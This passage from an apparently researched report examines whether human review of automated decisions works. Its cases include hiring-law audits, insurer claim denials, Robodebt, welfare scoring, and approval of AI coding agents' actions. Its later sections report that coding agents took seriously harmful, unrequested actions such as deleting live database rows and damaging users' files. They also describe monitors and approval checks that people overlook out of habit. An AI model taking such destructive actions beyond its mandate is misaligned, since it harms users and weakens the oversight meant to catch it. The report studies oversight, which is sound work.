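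The gap between 2% and 98% does not measure how many companies break the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and some applicant-tracking software may not score or select anyone. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition if its output is the only factor, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. Companies decide for themselves whether they meet it. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether it broke the law or was never covered. An employer can avoid the audit by saying that its managers give the score little weight, a loophole much like the one in Article 22.

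New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to find violations of Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that the city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State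 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Even an audit published on time can be incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 52 out of 150, or about 0.35, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If the 10 who advanced were men and the other 40 were women, the ratio would be about 0.55. Most published audits reported no ratios below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could fall below that threshold, depending on the demographics of the missing applicants.

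It is also hard to tell whether employers repeat the audit each year. The city keeps no public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so a visitor could not tell whether the employer had an audit the year before. The researchers started saving permanent copies for this reason, but one report disappeared before they had saved it, and they had to drop it from their data.

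### Five ways a review lapses

These cases show five ways scheduled reviews did not take place or took place in name only. Each leaves different evidence, so an outsider needs different records to detect each one.

| What happens | Example | Record needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed:** nobody carries out the review | The IRS never analysed its chat applications | A dated report for every review due |
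| **Late:** the review happens after the deadline | The IRS promised for November impact assessments that were due in April | The date of the review itself, as well as the date of publication |
| **Waived:** an official grants an exemption | The Energy Department waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos | The written reasons and any date for reconsidering them |
| **Avoided by reclassification:** the system moves to a category with no review duty | ICE relabelled its licence-plate reader a pilot | The earlier entry and the reason for the change |
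| **Filed without substance:** the organisation reports a review that shows little | A bias audit omits applicants whose sex or race is unknown | The data, the findings and any changes that followed |

Formal waivers appear to be rare. FedScoop found only a few, including one at Los Alamos for a tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a tool takes less work, rather than because agencies complete their reviews. To waive a safeguard, an official must assess the risk in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Agencies have reclassified tools without publishing any explanation.

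Federal reviews will probably become harder to check now that the April deadline has passed. M-25-21 sets no fixed interval between reviews, so agencies have no second shared deadline. The yearly inventory will continue, but it has no field for the date of the last reassessment.

The inventories are also incomplete. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish one, and other agencies may withhold uses that the law lets them keep secret. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. GAO also learned of several AI tools, supplied by contractors to help build criminal cases, that the IRS had left out of its inventory.

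## Does a person examine individual decisions when the procedure says so?

Organisations rarely publish how they review individual cases, so most of the evidence comes from regulators' investigations, leaked documents and lawsuits. Because investigators look where they suspect a problem, these cases cannot show how common token review is. But they show what the person assigned to review was doing, which ranges from nothing to reading every line of an AI agent's code.

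### Decisions that nobody reviewed

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software alone block drivers' accounts and for telling drivers too little about it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended accounts when they suspected fraud, for example because a driver seemed to have taken a detour to inflate the fare. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary suspension or permanent removal. Blocked drivers immediately lose income because they cannot accept rides. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

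Uber said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also said that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber reportedly defended its temporary suspensions over suspected fraud by saying they were usually brief, which does not answer the charge that nobody examined them. Uber considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers lost their accounts over low ratings, 126 in Europe in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB, and has appealed against the fine, but no court has yet given a final judgment.

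Uber maintains that its reviews existed, but the Australian government deliberately removed a manual check when it introduced the scheme known as Robodebt, which reclaimed supposed benefit overpayments between 2015 and 2019. Before Robodebt, when a person's tax record did not match the income they had reported to the benefits agency, an official looked into the difference and, if necessary, asked the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, software asked the person to explain the difference. If they did not, the software often calculated a debt by spreading their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

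Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. They earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight for which they had truthfully reported none, and would send them a demand to repay some of their benefits. An official with the payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

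Without the manual check, the agency could process as many as 20,000 cases a week, up from about 20,000 a year. The government conceded in 2019 that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful. Australia's Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

### Denials signed in batches

Insurance rules in many American states require a doctor to review a health claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handles claims for some routine tests through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test necessary. If it is, Cigna pays the claim. Otherwise, a Cigna medical director, who is a doctor, signs the denial.

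The news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reviewed internal Cigna records from 2022. Over two months, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time, and Alan Muney, the executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The average therefore does not show how long anyone spent reading a file.

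Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply on its website, Cigna said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that patients have already had the treatment, so nobody loses care. It also said that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. The 94% figure is irrelevant because paid claims need no review. Cigna did not explain in the reply what the doctors look at in the other 6%, or for how long.

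The case of Nick van Terheyden, a patient who is also a doctor, suggests that a doctor's judgment can add something to PxDx even when a plan covers a test only for listed diagnoses. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. It paid only after an outside doctor read the medical record and judged the test necessary.

Cigna had a financial reason not to open the files. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so ordinary reviews would have cost more than the denials saved.

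Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the software. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The ruling let part of the case proceed but did not decide what the doctors had done.

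Two named plaintiffs remain. In August 2026 both sides filed a joint stipulation asking for a new timetable (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2026). They proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status on 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Reviewers who almost never disagree

The Cigna records measure time. For two European systems, the best-known evidence is the override rate.

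From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked each person a set of questions, software assigned a group, and the clerk could then change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed 0.58% of the results.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

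As with the police officers in Durham, frequent agreement alone does not prove that officials failed to look. But an override rate does put a ceiling on the errors that reviewers can have corrected. The Polish clerks corrected at most 0.58% of the results, even if every change they made was right. Suppose that the software put 5% of people in the wrong group. The share of errors that the clerks corrected could then have been no higher than

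0.58 / 5 = 0.116,

or about 12%. They could have corrected every error only if the software was right at least 99.4% of the time, which would be remarkable for a questionnaire about something as uncertain as a person's job prospects. If VioGén's error rate were also 5%, the Spanish officers could in principle have corrected all its errors, provided that every one was an underestimate. So the Polish figure is much stronger evidence of token review than the Spanish one.

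Both rates may also understate officials' influence. Clerks and officers enter the answers, so someone who expects a bad result can slant an answer instead of overriding the software, and the override statistics won't include it.

### Staff with a target for agreeing

Reviewers may rarely disagree with automated decisions because their employer discourages it. The American insurer UnitedHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. At naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the software, case managers assembled the medical records and recommended whether to keep paying for the stay, and a naviHealth doctor made the final decision. The company has repeatedly called the software a guide.

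Internal documents that Ross and Herman (2023) obtained for the health news site STAT were much stricter. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the software's projection, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. If nH Predict projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 1% target allowed them 101. A case manager who obtained ten extra days for one patient would have to get the other nine out a combined nine days early.

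Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, and that naviHealth refused most of their requests for longer stays. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and for filing paperwork late.

UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth gave staff incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's coverage rules, not on the basis of a tool or a single performance goal. A naviHealth spokesperson added that the target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The target did cover a case manager's patients as a group, but every extension still used up part of the allowance. The accounts of discipline come from three former employees, but the target is in the company's own documents.

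The medical directors could have corrected for the pressure on case managers by reviewing each case independently, but a case from 2019 gives some reason to doubt that they did. Another insurer, which had hired naviHealth, stopped paying for an 85-year-old woman's nursing home care on her 17th day there. She had a shattered shoulder, and the software had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that prediction when concluding that she no longer qualified, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and a single case cannot show how naviHealth's doctors usually worked.

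A lawsuit in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota may produce better evidence. UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining claims in the lawsuit depend on whether it kept that promise. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations, and on how its internal AI review board oversaw the nH Predict software. UnitedHealth still denies that it used the software to make coverage decisions. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to apply for class-action status and says the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

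### Recruitment: real review for some candidates

Among the British employers that the ICO examined, managers often gave high scorers a real review and low scorers only a token one. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers, and in some cases nobody intervened at all. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied.

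Hiring managers and psychologists had sometimes helped configure the scoring, but the ICO did not count this as human involvement. This configuration happens long before any real candidate applies, so it cannot change the outcome for a particular person.

Some employers do not claim to review rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. A rejected candidate may be better off with one of these employers than with one whose managers click through red scores without examining them. An employer that knows its rejections are automated has less excuse for withholding the Article 22C safeguards, including human intervention on request.

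### AI agents: fewer approvals, more interruptions

Developers who use AI agents can often decide how closely to check the work. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it proceed without asking. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share of turns, or steps in the agent's work, that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%.

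Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not a loss of oversight. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with this interpretation but do not establish it, because they do not show whether users interrupted the turns that contained mistakes, and even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

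Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing the default to suit themselves as they got to know the product, according to Anthropic's study, which is reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

Interviews suggest that developers seldom watch an agent closely enough to catch a mistake as it happens. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers did most of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and agreeing a plan, or after it had finished. When they spotted trouble midway, they often relied on a rough cue such as an unusually long run. One said that redirecting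 the agent did not work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the finished work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer who had shipped a feature in the programming language Go said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer had carried out the review, but had not known Go a month earlier and so was poorly placed to recognise an error.

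Another developer also read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others were content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. How much developers review therefore seems to depend partly on how serious a mistake would be. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers choose "efficient, not perfect, oversight". They studied heavy users who mostly gave agents small tasks, so their findings may not hold for agents that work alone for hours.

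Anthropic has since moved most of this checking to software. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode an automated check examines each action and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly on the grounds that users approved 97% of requests to take an action. Like the Polish override rate, this figure does not by itself prove inattention, since most of the requests were probably harmless. However, Anthropic has other evidence that users approve requests out of habit, including an experiment in which most paid testers approved a planted dangerous command. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual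 actions. They may review more carefully when a request is rarer and easier to understand, although people also reject plans because they prefer another approach.

### Why reviews become a formality

The most common cause in these cases is volume. Software can quickly produce more decisions than an organisation's staff can read, as happened at Cigna and in large recruitment rounds. A developer using Claude Code could face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, each requiring a security decision. Volume may be enough on its own, since these developers' attention appears to have lapsed even though they had no target for agreeing with the software like the one at naviHealth.

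Targets make the shortage of time worse. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. For decisions made before treatment about whether to cover it, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes, according to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a group that campaigns for public health insurance. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed claims at Cigna for 15 years, said, "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," according to Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna*. Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee and says its policies don't encourage denials. A target that counts only finished cases gives reviewers no credit for opening a file, though an employer with a backlog can reasonably set a pace.

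Reviewers may also be penalized for disagreeing. At naviHealth, a longer stay counted against the case manager. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, listed fear of superiors' reactions among the reasons Polish clerks so rarely changed a result, along with lack of time and a belief that the process was objective. Disagreeing takes effort even where nobody punishes it. Developers who sent code back to an agent felt they had to reread all of it, because the agent might have changed something else.

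Finally, managers and outsiders often have no record of what the reviewer examined. British employers could not consistently show the ICO how they kept managers from deferring to the scores, and the plaintiffs in Minnesota needed a court order to obtain documents about UnitedHealth's oversight of its software. Cigna's scorecards showed how many cases each doctor had cleared, so a doctor who read every file would only have looked slower than one who signed them unread.

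## How many errors do reviewers catch?

A Cigna doctor who read every file would still have had to recognise which denials were wrong. The catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers recognise. In two large studies from 2026, reviewers caught 14% of dangerous commands in a coding session and about 80% of false matches in a face-comparison test. Much of the difference probably comes from how often errors occur and what reviewers can check them against, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

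### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer can challenge a wrong decision (a hit) or accept it (a miss), and can also challenge a correct decision (a false alarm). The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers challenge. It is a poor measure of reviewers' accuracy without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct decisions they challenge, because a reviewer who challenged everything would catch every error.

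Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two influences on these results. Sensitivity (d') is how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how suspicious a decision must look before the reviewer challenges it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check other systems' recommendations, points out that a reviewer's accuracy can change because they have become better at telling the difference or more suspicious. An accuracy score alone cannot show which happened.

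The formula for sensitivity is

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who catches 84% of errors and challenges 16% of correct decisions has positions of +1 and −1, so d' is 2. Someone who challenges wrong and correct decisions equally often has a d' of 0 and might as well pick cases at random.

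The best threshold depends on how rare errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for it. In simplified form, a reviewer should challenge a decision only if what they see is at least this many times likelier in a wrong decision than in a correct one:

(correct decisions / wrong decisions) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If half of all decisions are wrong and both kinds of reviewer mistake are equally bad, the formula gives 1. If 1% are wrong, it gives 99, so the reviewer needs far stronger evidence before objecting. The table applies the formula to 10,000 decisions, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the reviewer's d' is always 2.

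| Share of decisions that are wrong | Catch rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 4,207 of 5,000 | 793 of 5,000 |
| 10% | 46% | 461 of 1,000 | 161 of 9,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 of 100 | 5 of 9,900 |

The catch rate falls from 84% in the top row to 10% in the last, even though the reviewer is equally skilled in every row. The reviewer in the last row is not being careless, because using the top row's threshold there would catch 84 of the 100 errors but also mean challenging about 1,570 correct decisions.

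This changes if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the two parts of the formula cancel out, and the reviewer should be as suspicious as in the top row even though only 1% of decisions are wrong. Many reviews of benefits or computer security may be like this. But challenging a decision often harms the reviewer, as at naviHealth, while a miss harms someone else.

### Rare errors and long sessions

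People tend to miss rare things. Wolfe and colleagues described this effect in visual searches in 2005 and found it again among newly trained airport screeners in 2013 (both studies are cited in *Too Much of the Same*, 2026). Detection also declines the longer people keep watching, according to the research summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Someone who spends all day reviewing the output of software that rarely makes mistakes faces both problems.

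*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data for AI systems missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

Adding more labellers did not lower the miss rate in that condition. Suppose that three reviewers each miss an error 60% of the time, and the majority decides. The chance that at least two of them miss it is

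0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

or about 65%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. A majority vote helps only if each reviewer is more likely to catch the error than to miss it.

### The dangerous-command experiment

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic put a single error into a long run of harmless requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. As they worked, they had to approve or reject requests to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

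The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

The decline is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often it recurs. But habituation over a long session cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They also rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. On this evidence, a person who reviewed only what the software had missed would add little.

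Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected harmless requests, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise the danger or had stopped reading. If they rejected 3% of harmless requests, the share of all requests that real users reject, their d' would have been about 0.8. That would mean they had some ability to spot danger but very rarely objected.

With so many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger source of doubt. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose if a command destroyed something, which may have made them careless. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most manual approvals with its automated check, so it had an interest in a low human score. The experiment is good evidence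 that people can miss most of the obvious dangers they are shown, but it does not establish how often developers miss them on their own systems.

### Habituation in everyday use

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, which may be partly because a plan gives them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how different agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most requests show only a raw command on a single line. A user can compare a plan with what they asked for, but may not know what a command will do.

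*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Even a command that looks routine can be dangerous. The paper gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a common way to install software, which runs whatever code the script contains.

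Many users have stopped reviewing at least some commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. Manual approval also lets serious mistakes through. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Because these sessions had been flagged, the share among all sessions is probably much lower.

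The best evidence of habituation outside the laboratory comes from code review, in which a developer checks a proposed change before it becomes part of a program. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes had not become smaller. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

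Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which the paper attributes to longer queues rather than closer reading. This is consistent with tired reviewers approving by reflex, but experienced reviewers may instead have given the agents better instructions and so received better code. Deciding between these explanations would require counting the bugs that reviewers approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

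### Better software leaves harder errors

As software improves, its errors become rarer, and the ones that remain can be harder to spot. Face-recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is high enough. Raising the required score removes most false matches (pairs of photographs that show different people), and the ones that remain show people who look very much alike.

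Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed false matches from four commercial algorithms to 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs, nine of different people and three of the same person, with no time limit. At the most lenient of three security settings, volunteers caught about 92% of the false matches. At the strictest, they caught 79%, and their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart (d') fell from 1.81 to 1.24. At that setting, d' ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 depending on the algorithm, even though the four algorithms were about equally accurate.

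The strict setting is still a reasonable choice because it leaves far fewer errors after review. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000 it produces 1,000 false matches, and at one in 100,000 it produces ten. Reviewers with the volunteers' catch rates would miss at least 85 of the 1,000, but only about two of the ten. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the setting rather than the reviewers.

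The 79% probably overstates what untrained reviewers would achieve at work. Three-quarters of the pairs were false matches, which gave the volunteers good reason to answer "different". They also failed to recognise a third of the pairs that showed the same person. If a border system produced 1,000 matches, ten of them false, reviewers with these rates would catch about eight false ones and wrongly challenge about 330 travellers. The real number of false alarms would be lower, because Edakoth and colleagues deliberately picked same-person pairs with low similarity scores. Still, a border agency could hardly tolerate even a fraction of that number, and reviewers who became less suspicious to reduce it would miss more false matches.

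The volunteers also did not know what the algorithm had decided, whereas reviewers at work often do. Knowing the algorithm's decision could make reviewers less likely to object. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in a simulated procedure and found that wrong advice from a supposed AI system affected their judgments. Edakoth and colleagues, however, expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers.

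### Reviewers who change the wrong cases

Reviewers can intervene often and still fail to pick out the errors. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a 2021 online experiment in which people in Switzerland predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. Of the 292 participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation before submitting it.

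These 184 monitors changed 63% of the recommendations, so they did not simply approve them. However, they were no more likely to change the least accurate ones. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentile points, and 64% of the rest. Their changes to the least accurate quarter were also smaller, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the rest. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not adjust anything.

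The difference between 60% and 64% is small. If a change counts as a challenge, it corresponds to a d' of about −0.1, so the monitors had essentially no ability to tell bad recommendations from better ones. This is not very surprising, because they were mostly students, saw only the nine facts about each student that the model had already used, and got no feedback on their predictions. They had no information that could have revealed that a particular student had done much better or worse than the profile suggested.

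The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no software. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers warned this group in advance that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

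Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. The models still affected the results. Participants without software somewhat favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (January 2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

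Participants ignored much of the advice, but they ignored discriminatory advice no more often than the rest. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

Money may be part of the reason. The researchers paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the discriminatory model predicted performance more accurately (more than 91%, compared with about 85% for the fair model). A participant could have understood the warning and still put earnings first. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. Many organisations may not have told their reviewers which errors to catch.

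Frequent intervention is hard to interpret outside the laboratory too. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who see a computer-generated risk score for a defendant. Judges often override the scores, but there is little evidence on when this makes their decisions better or worse.

### Reviewers with their own evidence

Reviewers seem to do better when they can check the software's output against something else. Published studies of doctors reviewing AI-written medical notes, summarized in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), offer some support for this. In one study, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of the omissions. The tasks differed, so the source document may not account for the whole difference. Reviewers also vary a lot in skill,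 and twelve radiologists who looked for missing words caught between 42% and 92% of them.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants to a selective American university from 1 to 10 on their chance of admission. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2021–22 cycle. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The officers also had plenty of other evidence. If they had deferred to the software, applicants whose higher score was shown would have had a clear advantage.

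Showing officers the higher score had little or no effect on their decisions. It raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The officers could also read recommendation letters, which the models had not used, and the university did not automatically reject anyone for a low score.

The experiment rules out heavy deference to the scores but not a smaller influence. Only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores were admitted, and the margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point, or a quarter of that rate. Lee and colleagues also did not measure what share of errors the officers caught. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment could show only whether an arbitrary score swayed the officers.

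The best-known older evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. It conflicts with most of the research that Green (2022) reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. In August 2016 the county introduced software that scores calls to its child-welfare hotline from 1 to 20 by the risk to the child. Call workers see the score and decide whether to order an investigation. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In particular, the software sometimes read a zero where the county's records contained something else.

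De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. The software labelled the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. Workers ordered an investigation in 66% of the cases with this label, but in only 57% of those labelled by mistake.

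Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reasons, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range.

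A family can need an investigation for reasons the score does not cover, so the 57% is not a miss rate. But the difference of nine percentage points is modest, and most families with a mistaken label were still investigated. The workers also had not traced the wrong scores to a software fault, even though they were compensating for it in individual cases.

The Allegheny workers had several advantages over the reviewers in the experiments. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the software had misread them. Anthropic's testers had to judge a line of text, and the Swiss participants had only the facts that the model had already used. The Allegheny workers had also learned to assess calls before the software existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. Workers who joined later would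 not have had that practice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether they would correct the software's mistakes as often.

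## How often does review change the outcome?

Finding an error helps the person affected only if someone then changes the decision. Organisations usually change decisions through individual appeals or by re-examining a whole group of old cases. Most published figures come from appeals, and in three large systems between 30% and 81% of contested decisions were reversed. But people contest few decisions. When Michigan re-examined almost 63,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70% of them.

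### Appeals and disputes

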